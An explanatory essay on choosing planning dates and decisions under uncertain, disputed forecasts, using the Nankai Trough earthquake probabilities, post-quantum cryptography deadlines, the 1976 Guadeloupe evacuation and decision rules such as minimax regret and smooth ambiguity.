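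The committee drew four possible readings from the 1707 evidence and weighted them equally, which gave a mean of 1.83 metres and a standard deviation of 0.51 metres. For 1854 it used 1.13 metres with a standard deviation of 0.52 metres, applying the 1707 measurement error because no one had calculated one for 1854. For 1946, which has modern surveys, it used 1.02 metres, plus or minus 6 centimetres.

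The 1707 earthquake, with an uplift of 1.83 metres, came 147 years before the next one, which had an uplift of 1.13 metres and was followed by a wait of about 91 years. Both intervals work out at about 80 years per metre, so the latest uplift of 1.02 metres would mean a wait of 82 years, ending in 2028. But the fit rests on only two completed intervals. If the 1707 uplift was one standard deviation higher or lower than estimated, that interval would give 63 or 111 years per metre. The committee's full calculation allows for such errors and for the years that have already passed without an earthquake, and it gives a longer wait of 96 years.

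The port's rate of sinking is a more awkward problem. The model requires Murotsu to sink about 11 millimetres a year between earthquakes, but recent surveys find 5 to 7. At that pace the port would need between 146 and 204 years to lose the height it gained in 1946, which would move the average date to the 2090s or later. The committee replies that recent rates may not match the long-term one, since other processes also move the ground, and that may be right. Instruments can at least keep measuring the sinking, but nobody will find out for certain which rod the harbour officials used.

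The underlying rule is also open to doubt. Data from one port may not represent a 700-kilometre trough whose earthquakes break different sections. The committee cites a study of small repeating earthquakes that do not follow the rule. It also cites one analysis in which the rule fails for Nankai when the record goes back to 684, and another in which it holds if the 1605 earthquake is left out. A computer simulation of the trough gives the rule some support, producing similar behaviour by a different mechanism.

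The plain model also assumes that all the earthquakes are alike, although the committee now stresses how much they vary, and it depends heavily on the same 1605 earthquake. People in Kyoto hardly felt that earthquake, yet its tsunami damaged a wide stretch of coast, and some researchers think it happened outside the Nankai Trough. Leaving it out makes the gap from 1498 to 1707 a single interval of 209 years. The model's range for the probability of an earthquake within 30 years then falls to 4–30 percent, with an average of about 20 percent.

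### Whether the two figures should stay apart

The committee's first claim, that science cannot show either model to be superior, seems sound. Testing such models properly would require many earthquakes, and only one or two occur each century.

The committee gave equal weights to the four readings of the 1707 uplift because it could not rank them, but it declined to weight the two models, which it also could not rank. Weighting the models equally would have produced a single figure of about 55 percent. One can defend the difference, since the readings concern a single measurement and the models concern how the trough works, but the committee does not explicitly make that argument.

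Science Japan rightly warns readers not to merge the two results into "20–90 percent or higher". That span is not a 70 percent interval under either model, and it makes 55 percent look like the natural middle, although that figure lies outside the main range of both. A planner can instead pool the models by averaging their probabilities. Giving the higher model a weight *w* produces an average of 40 + 30*w* percent, which is always between 40 and 70. Someone who needs a single number for a cost calculation can reasonably use this average, as long as the two original figures are shown alongside it.

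### The 26 percent line

Since 2018 the committee has also sorted earthquakes into ranks, because percentages confused people or sounded too low to worry about. The top rank for ocean trench earthquakes, Rank III, covers those with at least a 26 percent chance of occurring within 30 years. The committee places both Nankai estimates in Rank III and concludes that the need to prepare has not changed.

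That is true of both averages but not of the whole lower range, which begins at 20 percent. Without the 1605 earthquake, the plain model's average is about 20 percent, which belongs in the second rank. The committee accepts that this version would be more suitable if researchers showed that the 1605 earthquake was unrelated to the trough.

The Nankai Trough earthquake can keep its top rank without the 1605 earthquake, but for a different reason. The slip-size dependent model uses only the last three earthquakes, so its result doesn't change. Suppose the plain model gives 20 percent and the slip-size dependent model gives 70. Their weighted average exceeds 26 percent if the second model gets more than 12 percent of the weight, and it is hard to justify giving it less when there is so little to say against either model. The top rank is therefore fairly secure, but it covers everything from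 26 percent to near certainty, so it gives an official little help in comparing this earthquake with another.

### Stressing the higher figure

The committee strongly recommends that authorities show residents the rank. If authorities need a number, the committee prefers that they emphasise 60–90 percent or higher, on the principle "act when in doubt". The Headquarters adds that this range contains the old figure of 80 percent, so plans based on that figure remain valid.

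"Act when in doubt" is a good rule for a coast facing a tsunami, because preparing too early does far less harm than preparing too late. But it is a rule about action, and it works just as well with the lower figure. A sea wall that is worth its price when the earthquake has a 40 percent chance is also worth it at 70. The choice of figure only matters for measures that cost between 40 and 70 percent of the loss they would prevent, assuming all of that loss would fall within the 30 years. Stressing the higher figure makes those measures look worthwhile without anyone having argued that they are.

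It can also mislead a ministry dividing money between regions. The committee calculates the risk from other ocean trenches without uplift data, usually with the plain model, so the comparable Nankai figure is 20–50 percent. Critics had made a similar complaint about the old 80 percent figure, which they thought a special method had inflated.

In public use, the advice does bring back a favoured estimate, though less strongly than in 2013, because the lower figure now appears in the main text and the committee will update both figures every January. The Earthquake Research Committee's *Update of Earthquake Probabilities from Long-Term Evaluations* (2026), the first of these updates, moved the base date forward by a year. In August 2026 Nippon.com's *Latest Damage Estimates for the Nankai Trough and Tokyo Inland Earthquakes* (2026) still gave the two ranges from the previous September, but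 in March 2026 Sing Tao Headline, reporting on the new advisory figures, put the 30-year chance at 80 percent and mentioned no other number.

### Local officials and the ten-year target

The first local reactions were unhappy. Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the gap between the two results extremely confusing and asked the national government for a clearer explanation, according to Tokyo Weekender. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared that a wider range would make residents less careful. An official from Wakayama Prefecture could not tell how people would react. In Kochi Prefecture, where Murotsu lies, an official expected to concentrate on the higher probability, as the committee had advised. This suggests that officials may quickly go back to using one figure even when two are published. Experiments can test whether conflicting figures make people less prepared.

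The committee's chair, Naoshi Hirata, claimed little precision for either result. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) quotes him as saying that the earthquake "may be more than 30 years away but may come within a year".

The national plan hardly depends on the dispute. In July 2025, before the revision, the government set a goal of cutting the worst-case death toll of 298,000 by 80 percent within ten years, to about 60,000. It also expanded the area with special preparation duties to 723 municipalities. The plan relies on tsunami shelters, stronger buildings and evacuation drills, which save lives whenever the earthquake comes. In the official estimates, tsunami deaths exceed 200,000 if few people leave at once, and fall to around 90,000 if warnings work and most people leave early.

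The death toll and the probabilities describe different events, although news reports often print them together. The estimate of 298,000 deaths is for an earthquake of about magnitude 9, the largest the trough could produce. The committee has found no trace of one in about 1,400 years of written history or 5,000 years of sediments, and thinks such earthquakes are at least ten times rarer than ordinary great ones. Neither 80 percent nor 60–90 percent is therefore the chance of 298,000 deaths. The government plans for the largest earthquake because the loss would be so great.

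The choice of model does affect the order of work. With the central settings used above, the chance of a great earthquake before a ten-year programme is finished is about 7 percent in the plain model and about 25 percent in the other. Drills and marked escape routes take months to set up, while strengthening a town's houses takes years. A council that gives the second model any real weight has good reason to do the quicker work first.

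## Choosing a planning date from a range

A Japanese council can do its quick work first without knowing which earthquake model is right, but a contract to strengthen a school still needs a completion date. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), a paper on scoring forecasts, lists decision making, tradition, reporting requirements and ease of communication as reasons people want a single number. The right planning date depends on the range and on how bad it would be to be ready too late compared with too early.

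### One date from two costs

Suppose a measure is ready at date *d* and the event arrives at date *T*. If the event comes first, each year of lateness costs L. If the measure is ready first, each year of waiting costs E, which covers interest on money spent sooner than necessary, upkeep, and the lost chance to buy a better version later. The total cost is

L × (*d* − *T*) if the event comes first, and E × (*T* − *d*) if the measure does.

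Now imagine postponing *d* by a short time, say a year. The delay costs L if the event has already arrived, which has probability F(*d*), and saves E if it has not. Postponing pays as long as the expected saving is the larger of the two. At the best date they are equal:

L × F(*d*) = E × (1 − F(*d*)), so F(*d*) = E/(E + L).

The best planning date is therefore a percentile of the arrival distribution, and the right percentile depends on how bad each year of being late is compared with each year of being early. If they are equally bad, the best date is the median. If each year late is nine times as bad, the best date is the 10th percentile.

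Operations researchers use the same formula for the newsvendor problem. A newsagent who buys a paper for 40 pence and sells it for a pound loses 40 pence on each unsold copy and misses 60 pence of profit on each customer who finds none left. The best order is the 60th percentile of demand, because 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6. In the planning problem, the date takes the place of the number of copies.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a given percentile is the best forecast to report only under penalties that are "generalized piecewise linear", a family that includes the penalty above. Gneiting also insists that forecasters know either the penalty in advance or which statistic to report. A planner for whom each late year is nine times as bad as each early one should therefore ask experts for the date by which they see a 10 percent chance of arrival. Experts asked for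 a best guess may give the mode, the median or the mean instead of that date.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) restates the condition on penalties in a more general form, in which the penalty can be linear in any increasing function of the date. A planner who discounts distant costs at the same rate for lateness and earliness therefore chooses the same percentile as one who doesn't discount. Discounting also keeps the cost of waiting finite if the event never comes.

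The next table applies the rule to the equal-weight linear pool of A, B and C. The pool gives 22.7 percent by year 5 and another 17.3 percent by year 10, so it reaches 25 percent at 5 + 5 × (25 − 22.7)/17.3 = 5.7 years.

| Cost of a late year to an early year (L:E) | Percentile | Planning date (years from now) | Latest start if the lead time is 4 years | Latest start if the lead time is 10 years |
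|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50th | 14.6 | in 10.6 years | in 4.6 years |
| 3:1 | 25th | 5.7 | in 1.7 years | 4.3 years ago |
| 9:1 | 10th | 2.2 | 1.8 years ago | 7.8 years ago |

Two planners who accept the same pooled forecast can therefore choose dates twelve years apart if one thinks being late is no worse than being early and the other thinks it is nine times worse. They would do better to discuss the consequences of being early or late than to argue about the forecast.

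### When the latest start has passed

The last two columns subtract the lead time from the planning date. A negative result means that the planner has missed the best date to start. The planner should still start the measure now, because every further year of delay adds to the expected cost.

Paying to finish sooner then becomes worthwhile. With a ratio of 9:1 and a ten-year lead time, the measure will be ready in year 10, when the pooled chance of arrival is 40 percent. During the final year the chance averages about 38 percent, so finishing in nine years instead of ten saves 9 × 0.38 − 0.62, or about 2.8 times E, and the planner should pay up to that much for the faster schedule. At 3:1 the saving falls to about half of E, and at 1:1 there is no reason to hurry. Quicker measures that protect only the most valuable things can also cover part of the gap.

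When the latest start date has already passed, the disagreement about timing can also stop affecting the decision. C expects the event later than A and B do, but C's 10th percentile is still year 10. For a ten-year measure at 9:1, the latest start is today on C's forecast and was some years ago on A's and B's, so all three forecasts lead to the same decision.

### Where the rule fails

The formula assumes that every late year adds the same loss, but some losses happen only once. If an earthquake hits a school that has not been strengthened, the damage is the same whether the builders were due next month or in twenty years. Postponing readiness by a year causes this one-time loss, K, only if the event comes in that year. The planner should therefore compare E with K multiplied by the chance that the event happens in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet.

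In the pooled forecast, that chance stays between 2.8 and 6.5 percent a year for the whole 40 years. If K is more than about 36 times E, the measure should be ready as soon as possible. If K is less than about 15 times E, the measure isn't worth having at any time in those 40 years. Between those values, the planner has to work out the total cost for each candidate date. So when the risk is a single large loss, the best choice is often to have the measure ready now or not at all, rather than at some date in between.

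A plan usually contains several measures with different lead times. At a cost ratio of 3:1, evacuation drills that take a year to organise could begin in year 4.7, while a ten-year rebuilding programme should have begun 4.3 years ago. If the measures also have different cost ratios, their completion dates will differ too. Setting one date for the whole package would start the quick work earlier than necessary or delay the slow work even further.

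The rule is least useful when early and late arrival call for different plans. Suppose an organisation would have to disconnect its exposed systems if arrival were early, but could replace them in an orderly way if it were late. A date halfway between doesn't help it choose. It has to compare the expected costs of whole plans, or carry out parts of each. Policy on transformative AI may have this problem, as well as a dispute about what L and E are.

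### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

Quantum computers threaten the public-key cryptography now in common use, which lets computers agree on a secret key over an open line and check who signed a message or a software update. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, estimates that breaking their encryption would take between 0.5 million and 320 million physical qubits, the basic hardware units of a quantum computer. The best machines of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first replacement standards in August 2024, so organisations know what to install and have to choose a deadline.

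Michele Mosca, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Waterloo, put the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to change the encryption, and *z* the number of years until the machine exists. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

some of the data will be readable while it still matters. Attackers can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when they have the machine, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". The last message sent before the change needs protection for another *x* years.

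With a single value for *z*, the inequality gives a yes or a no. With an arrival distribution, it gives a probability, F(*x* + *y*). The cost rule still applies, except that the planner subtracts *x* from the date at percentile E/(E + L) to get the planning date, then subtracts *y* to get the latest start. This calculation assumes that someone is recording the traffic, which is more likely for a foreign ministry than for a small business.

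Digital signatures usually have no *x*, because a forger needs the machine at the time of the forgery and recording old signatures doesn't help. The exception is equipment that cannot update the code it uses to check signatures. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST notes that makers must build the new signatures into such equipment from the start if it will be in service for many years.

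### What the experts expect

The longest-running survey on the question is reported in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, written for the Global Risk Institute. They asked 26 experts how likely someone was to build a machine able to break RSA-2048, a common form of public-key encryption, in under 24 hours. The experts' answers averaged 28–49 percent within ten years and 51–70 percent within fifteen.

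Each expert ticked a band of probability. The analysts averaged the low ends of the bands and, separately, the high ends, using an equal-weight linear pool each time, so the resulting ranges are not 80% intervals.

*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) had put the ten-year figure at 19–34 percent a year earlier. The consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, doubts that the rise reflects a real change of opinion. The middle band runs from 30 to 70 percent and the panel has shrunk from 37 experts to 26 in two years, so two or three people changing bands can move the average. Nobody on the panel works in China. Ivezic also points out that several papers published after the survey closed cut the estimated size of the machine, which would support earlier dates.

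Both sides of this exchange have a commercial interest in quantum security. Ivezic's firm advises on it, and the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ, where Mosca and Piani work, offers quantum-safe products. These interests are a reason to check the high reading with some care. They matter less for the low reading, which already gives more than a one in four chance within ten years.

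The next table gives planning dates based on the survey, counted from the start of 2026 and assuming that the probability is spread evenly between the published points. This assumption probably puts too much probability in the first few years. If the first five years hold the same share of the ten-year chance as in the high reading of the 2024 survey, the 3:1 and 9:1 dates are less than a year later.

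| L:E | Nothing to keep secret, low reading | Nothing to keep secret, high reading | Five-year secrets, low reading | Five-year secrets, high reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2040 | 2036 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 3:1 | 2034 | 2031 | 2029 | 2026 |
| 9:1 | 2029 | 2028 | 2024 | 2023 |

Ivezic thinks the difference between 28 and 49 percent is irrelevant in practice. That is right for secrets at 9:1, since both dates have passed. But for a system with no secrets at 3:1, the two dates are nearly four years apart, which is long enough to affect whether an organisation replaces equipment early or waits for it to wear out.

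### Whether the deadlines follow from the range

NIST settled its timetable in October 2026. It will "deprecate" the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Owners may keep using a deprecated method but must assess and accept the risk. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) traces the 2035 date to National Security Memorandum 10, which had made that year the target for the whole federal government.

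The most sensitive federal systems have less time. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 2026) gives them until the end of 2030 to replace the methods that establish secret keys and the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures. It excludes national security systems, which have their own rules. Two days later, the Office of Management and Budget issued *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), asking agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, according to MeriTalk.

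Other governments preparing for the same quantum computing threat have chosen different years. According to *UK post-quantum cryptography*, by the trade association techUK, Australia recommends finishing the move to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. The European Union wants high-risk uses in critical infrastructure moved by 2030 and medium-risk uses by 2035, and Japan aims for 2035 for government systems. The British dates of 2028, 2031 and 2035 are advice with no legal force.

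The UK's NCSC based its 2035 date on lead times. It judges that ten years is enough for standards to appear, suppliers to build products around them, and most organisations to install them. It allows two to three years for finding vulnerable systems and making a plan, and another two to three for the first replacements. The date would therefore be the same if every expert moved their forecast for the quantum computer's arrival by five years.

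American officials reason in a similar way. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), the draft of NIST's timetable, Moody, Perlner and colleagues observe that a new standard has historically taken 10 to 20 years to reach full use, because companies must build it into products that others then buy and install. Counting from 2024, that gives 2034 to 2044, so meeting a 2035 deadline would require one of the faster transitions on record. NIST acknowledges in the final version that the new deadlines "leave little margin", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). The executive order contains no estimate of when the machine will arrive.

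In the survey, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 is 28–49 percent. Under the cost rule, 2035 is then the best date for a system with no secrets if a late year costs between 1.0 and 2.6 times as much as an early one. That seems plausible for a building's door locks or a parking meter. For data that must stay secret for five years, the relevant chance is 51–70 percent, and 2035 is best only if a late year costs less than an early one, which nobody responsible for medical records is likely to believe.

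The end-2030 deadline for secret keys has a similar weakness. Five-year secrets sent on the day of the deadline need protection until the end of 2035, so the deadline fits the same low ratios of 1.0 to 2.6. For the government's most valuable data, the ratio is surely higher and the best date has probably passed. An official can then only choose the earliest year that organisations can meet, which the phrase "as feasible" reflects. An earlier deadline might also do harm if suppliers had no tested products to sell by then.

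The order of the deadlines therefore fits the range. Sensitive systems come before ordinary ones, and secret keys, which are already at risk from recorded traffic, come before signatures. The specific years are based on lead times. That is defensible for the most sensitive data, because the range and the costs together support only "as soon as possible". For ordinary systems there is a real choice between 2031 and 2040, and neither government has published the costs that would justify its decision.

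Feasibility can also change, because agencies that start listing their vulnerable systems late lengthen their own lead times. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 24 large agencies. According to MeriTalk, none had fully carried out all three of the preparations the office examined: listing vulnerable systems, estimating the money needed, and testing the replacements.

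### The changes of late 2026

The rise in the survey figures had a modest effect on the planning date. On the high reading, it moved the 3:1 date for a system with no secrets from 2032 to 2031. A planner who uses the whole distribution does not have to start again each time a survey or laboratory produces a new number.

On 30 November the AI company Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards and said that the work had lowered its "long-term confidence" in them, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026). Two days later the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. In a joint statement the same day, the agency and its co-signers said they saw no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography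 from recent advances in AI, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports.

The attack is far from practical. IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack requires, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The NCSC kept its timetable and stressed that organisations should finish their most urgent work by 1 January 2031.

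The episode is relevant to E because an organisation that moves first may install a method that later turns out to be weak, and have to pay for a second change. Lyubashevsky warned against premature changes for this sort of reason. But waiting to be sure leaves in place the old encryption, which a quantum computer would certainly break. Organisations can reduce the risk by building systems that let them swap one method for another. They can also run an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST regards running both as temporary because it adds cost and complexity.

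Money is probably the smaller part of E. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group told The Korea Times that the whole change might cost 2.5 to 5 percent of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. If it costs 4 percent and the interest rate is 5 percent a year, finishing a year sooner costs 0.2 percent of an annual IT budget in interest. L is then nine times E if finishing a year late does damage worth only 1.8 percent of that budget. Scrapping equipment early, or taking staff away from more pressing security work, would raise E by an amount each organisation has to estimate for itself.

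### When early action does the damage

In some cases acting early imposes a much larger burden, and people other than the planner bear it. The usual example is the 1976 evacuation on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean. After a year of growing earthquake activity, La Soufrière, the volcano above the town of Basse-Terre, began throwing out steam and old rock in July. Groundwater boiling under the summit can cause such explosions without any new magma. People feared that magma would follow and send a cloud of hot gas and ash down the slopes. In 1902 such a cloud from Mont Pelée, on nearby Martinique, had killed nearly 30,000 people in and around Saint-Pierre, which the authorities had not evacuated.

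The volcanologists disagreed in public. Haroun Tazieff, who ran volcano monitoring at the Institut de Physique du Globe in Paris, thought the explosions were only steam and saw no need to evacuate anyone. Claude Allègre, the institute's director, and the volcanologist Robert Brousse took the danger of a magmatic eruption seriously, partly because the ash seemed to contain fresh volcanic glass. On 15 August the prefect ordered more than 70,000 people to leave, and they stayed away for over three months. The steam explosions continued into 1977, but no major eruption followed and the volcano killed nobody. Later examination did not confirm the reports of fresh glass.

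Families had meanwhile lost wages, harvests and months of ordinary schooling, and the local economy suffered long after they returned. Many people concluded that Tazieff had been right. But the outcome alone doesn't settle whether the evacuation was justified, because a town that faces a 10 percent chance of destruction survives nine times out of ten. The evacuation was justified if the probability that officials could reasonably have assigned to destruction in August was high enough to warrant these losses.

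An eruption is a single large loss, so the comparison is between the burden of one more week away and the chance of an eruption in that week. Suppose an eruption would have killed 30,000 of the 70,000 people if they had stayed. All figures here are illustrative. At a 1 percent chance per week, each week of evacuation saves 300 lives on average, so each life saved requires about four and a half years of one person's displacement, which few people would call too much. At 0.01 percent, each life saved requires about 450 years of displacement, and the case for sending people home becomes strong.

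A prefect who gave equal weight to one expert's estimate of 1 percent and another's of zero would use 0.5 percent. At that probability, the evacuation would mean about nine years of displacement per life saved, and it still looks justified. The prefect could therefore act without the experts agreeing. But the answer depended on whether the higher estimate, which rested partly on the glass, deserved equal weight. The prefect also had to redo the calculation every week, because a probability that justified leaving in August might not have justified staying away in November.

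The Guadeloupe evacuation is a stronger argument for counting E accurately than against early dates in general, because its costs were unusual. Each week of evacuation cost about as much as the week before and left the town no safer for the next one. An organisation that changes its encryption in 2030, by contrast, still has the new encryption in 2035, and has mostly spent money it would have had to spend anyway. It therefore takes a much lower probability to justify an early date for a permanent measure than for a temporary one.

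## Deciding when the probabilities themselves are disputed

The prefect of Guadeloupe could act on a 0.5 percent chance only by giving two experts equal weight. Often nobody can justify equal weights or any others, and each party to the decision insists on its own expert. Japan's earthquake committee responded to this problem by publishing two probabilities side by side. That is enough for a committee that only publishes forecasts, but someone paying for a sea wall still has to decide what to do.

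### A set of forecasts

A planner in this position can keep a set of distributions containing every forecast that there is no good reason to exclude. Two curves summarise the set. For each date *t*, the upper arrival curve gives the highest chance of arrival by *t* under any forecast in the set, and the lower arrival curve gives the lowest.

For the three invented experts, the upper curve is 50 percent in year 5, 70 percent in year 10 and 85 percent in year 20. The lower curve is 3, 10 and 30 percent. A's forecast is the highest at every date and C's the lowest, so the two curves are A's and C's forecasts. If the forecasts crossed, the upper curve would combine parts of several forecasts and might match nobody's view. The curves also lose information, because they leave room for forecasts unlike any expert's. For example, a forecast that followed C until year 9 and then jumped to A's 70 percent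 would fit between them. For a decision that depends on more than one date, calculating with the experts' own forecasts is safer.

The case for using a set of probabilities comes from situations where evidence is thin. In *Climate change assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) ask how a policymaker should use the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which usually come as ranges of probability. They recall an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. One coin has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and nobody knows anything about a second coin. Someone forced to name a single chance of heads would say one half for both. Yet many people would rather bet on the coin they know, and a person who maximises expected value using one probability for each outcome can't have that preference.

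The planner still has to leave out indefensible forecasts, or the set may run from almost no chance to near certainty.

### Three plans

Suppose a government is choosing between three plans for protecting a port. If the event arrives within ten years and the port is unprotected, the loss is 20. Full protection now costs 10. A staged plan costs 4 and halves that loss. Delay costs 2 and leaves the port unprotected for the ten years. All three plans protect the port fully after year ten, so only the chance that the event arrives before then matters. Expert A puts that chance at 70 percent, B at 40 percent and C at 10 percent.

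Under A's forecast, delay has an expected cost of 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 16, and the staged plan has an expected cost of 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11. The same method gives the other entries.

| Plan | Expected cost under A | Under B | Under C | Highest | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Delay | 16 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Staged plan | 11 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 8 |

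Each plan is the cheapest under one of the forecasts, so the government can't avoid the dispute by choosing a plan that is best under all of them.

### The worst expected outcome

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each plan by its worst expected result across the set and choosing the plan whose worst result is best. For costs, this means choosing the plan with the lowest figure in the "Highest" column. That plan is full protection, at 10 against 11 for the staged plan, so by this rule the government should protect the port now.

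Bradley and colleagues call the rule simple to use but arguably too cautious, because it ignores the rest of the spread. In the table, choosing full protection over the staged plan saves the government 1 if A is right, but costs it 2 more if B is right and 5 more if C is right. Every plan here costs at least as much when the event is more likely to come early, so A's forecast is always the worst. The rule is meant to respect the whole range of forecasts, but here it leads the government to the same choice as using only A's, the earliest.

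The result is also fragile, because full protection beats the staged plan only when the chance of early arrival is above 60 percent. If A's forecast fell from 70 percent to 59, the decision would flip, even if B's and C's stayed the same. A planner who uses this rule therefore has to be very sure that the most extreme forecast belongs in the set.

The planner can remove some of the excess caution by scoring each plan on a weighted average of its worst and best results. With a weight *a* on the worst, the staged plan scores 11*a* + 5(1 − *a*). It beats full protection when *a* is below five sixths and delay when *a* is above one sixth, so only a very pessimistic or very optimistic government would choose anything else. Because the weight describes the government's attitude, not evidence about the event, officials can settle it without judging between the experts.

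### Regret

Under minimax regret, the government instead chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. A plan's regret under a forecast is its expected cost minus that of the best plan under the same forecast. Under A, the lowest expected cost is 10, so the staged plan has a regret of 1 and delay has a regret of 6. Under B, the staged plan is best, so its regret is zero. Under C, delay is best at 4, and full protection has a regret of 6. The government therefore chooses the staged plan because its regret is never more than 1. Each of the other plans has a regret of 6 under at least one forecast.

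The worst-case rule and minimax regret lead to different choices because only minimax regret counts money wasted on unnecessary protection. Minimax regret therefore suits disputes in which one side fears disaster and the other fears waste, and it gives each side a figure to check.

The usual objection to minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody wants can change which plan is chosen. Suppose an insurer offers the port a policy with a premium of 18 that pays 40 if the event comes within ten years. The port stays unprotected during that time. The policy's expected cost is 18 minus 20 times the chance of arrival, or 4 under A, 10 under B and 16 under C. The best result under A is now 4 instead of 10, so the staged plan's largest regret rises to 7. The largest regret stays at 6 for full protection and is 12 for the policy. Full protection is now the minimax regret choice, although the government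 has learned nothing about the event and isn't buying the policy.

Defenders can reply that a missed opportunity is a real loss and that a new opportunity should count. But the objection matters in practice, because someone who controls the list of options can steer the result. Officials should list only plans they would seriously carry out, and check whether the choice stays the same when they remove each losing plan, as it does in the original table.

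### Putting weights on the forecasts

The philosopher John Broome rejects the search for special rules. Bradley and colleagues quote his advice to keep expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". With equal weights, the chance of early arrival is 40 percent, so the average cost is 8 for the staged plan and 10 for each of the other two. Critics answer that a government may reasonably refuse to base a large decision on weights made up to fill a gap.

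In this example, the staged plan has the lowest expected cost whenever the weighted chance is between 20 and 60 percent. If the other two experts share the remaining weight equally, full protection becomes the best choice only when A has more than about 78 percent of the weight, and delay only when C does. The parties can therefore disagree about the weights and still agree on the plan, as long as nobody gives one expert nearly all the weight. Before choosing an unusual decision rule, a planner should check whether any defensible weights would change the plan.

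Averaging has another limitation. Full protection and delay tie at 10, though the cost of delay ranges from 4 to 16 depending on who is right and full protection always costs the same. Peter Klibanoff and colleagues designed their "smooth ambiguity" model of 2005 for people who care about this spread. The planner transforms each expected result before averaging:

V = *w*₁φ(U₁) + … + *w*ₙφ(Uₙ),

where Uᵢ is the plan's expected value under forecast *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight on that forecast, and φ is a curve that flattens as results improve. Bad results then count for more than good ones.

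Squaring the costs has this effect. Full protection scores 100, delay (256 + 100 + 16)/3 = 124, and the staged plan (121 + 64 + 25)/3 = 70, where lower is better. This breaks the tie between full protection and delay in favour of full protection, but the staged plan still comes first. A stronger dislike of spread means a higher power, and full protection overtakes the staged plan only beyond the eleventh power. The worst-case rule is the limit as the power increases, which gives some idea of how extreme that rule is here.

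The smooth ambiguity model still requires weights on the competing probabilities, and the parties could not agree on those weights. Bradley and colleagues question whether someone who has trouble forming precise probabilities would find it any easier to form precise weights over them.

### When the stakes decide how wide the set should be

All the rules so far except smooth ambiguity give the same answer if every cost is multiplied by 1,000. Brian Hill, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, thinks that is a mistake. A rough guess about the chance of being caught may be enough for someone deciding whether to ride a bus without a ticket, but someone deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town should want far more confidence in the estimated chance of an accident, even if the two choices look the same apart from the size of the stakes.

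Hill's approach uses nested sets of probability estimates. The innermost set holds the best estimates. The planner can be more confident in each larger set, because a wider claim is more likely to be true. The planner first works out how much is at stake, then how much confidence such a decision requires, and takes the smallest set that reaches that level. The planner then applies an ordinary decision rule, such as comparing options by their worst expected outcome, to that set alone.

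Suppose the government's best estimate for the port is 40 percent, with medium confidence in a range of 30 to 50 percent and high confidence only in the widest range, 10 to 70 percent. At the best estimate, the staged plan has the lowest expected cost, 8. Over the medium range, its worst expected cost is 9, still less than the 10 for full protection. Over the widest range it is 11, so full protection is the better choice. A small fishing harbour could reasonably use the medium range and choose the staged plan, while the country's main container port, with the same table multiplied by 1,000, used the widest range and paid for full protection. The extreme caution of the worst-case rule then applies only to decisions where the stakes justify it.

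The IPCC's findings fit this structure fairly well because many of its probabilities come with one of five levels of confidence. Its fifth report had high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the world by between 1.5 and 4.5°C in the long run, but only medium confidence that the warming was very unlikely to exceed 6°C. A planner with little at stake can use both findings, but one with a great deal at stake should use only the first, which leaves open a larger chance of extreme warming. The levels only need to be ranked, so nobody has to say how many times more confident "high" is than "medium".

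Hill's framework still requires someone to measure the stakes, decide how much confidence they call for, and choose the final rule. An official who dislikes the answer could adjust any of these afterwards, so it would help to fix them before anyone sees the results. Scientists also rarely provide the whole family of sets, so planners have to fill in the missing confidence levels themselves. In separate work, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill have proposed a more systematic use of the IPCC's confidence and likelihood language. They defend the proposal in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025) against a critic who recommended that the panel not adopt it.

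### Robust decision making

These rules require a list of plans and a manageable set of forecasts. In real disputes, the parties often also disagree about how the system works and what counts as a good result. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) offers a method for such cases called robust decision making. It begins with the plans and uses a computer to look for the conditions in which each one fails.

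The analysts first ask the parties what actions are available in the near term, what uncertain factors are outside anyone's control, how each party would measure success, and how these might be related. A computer model then combines the answers into hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one guess about how the world works with one choice of plan.

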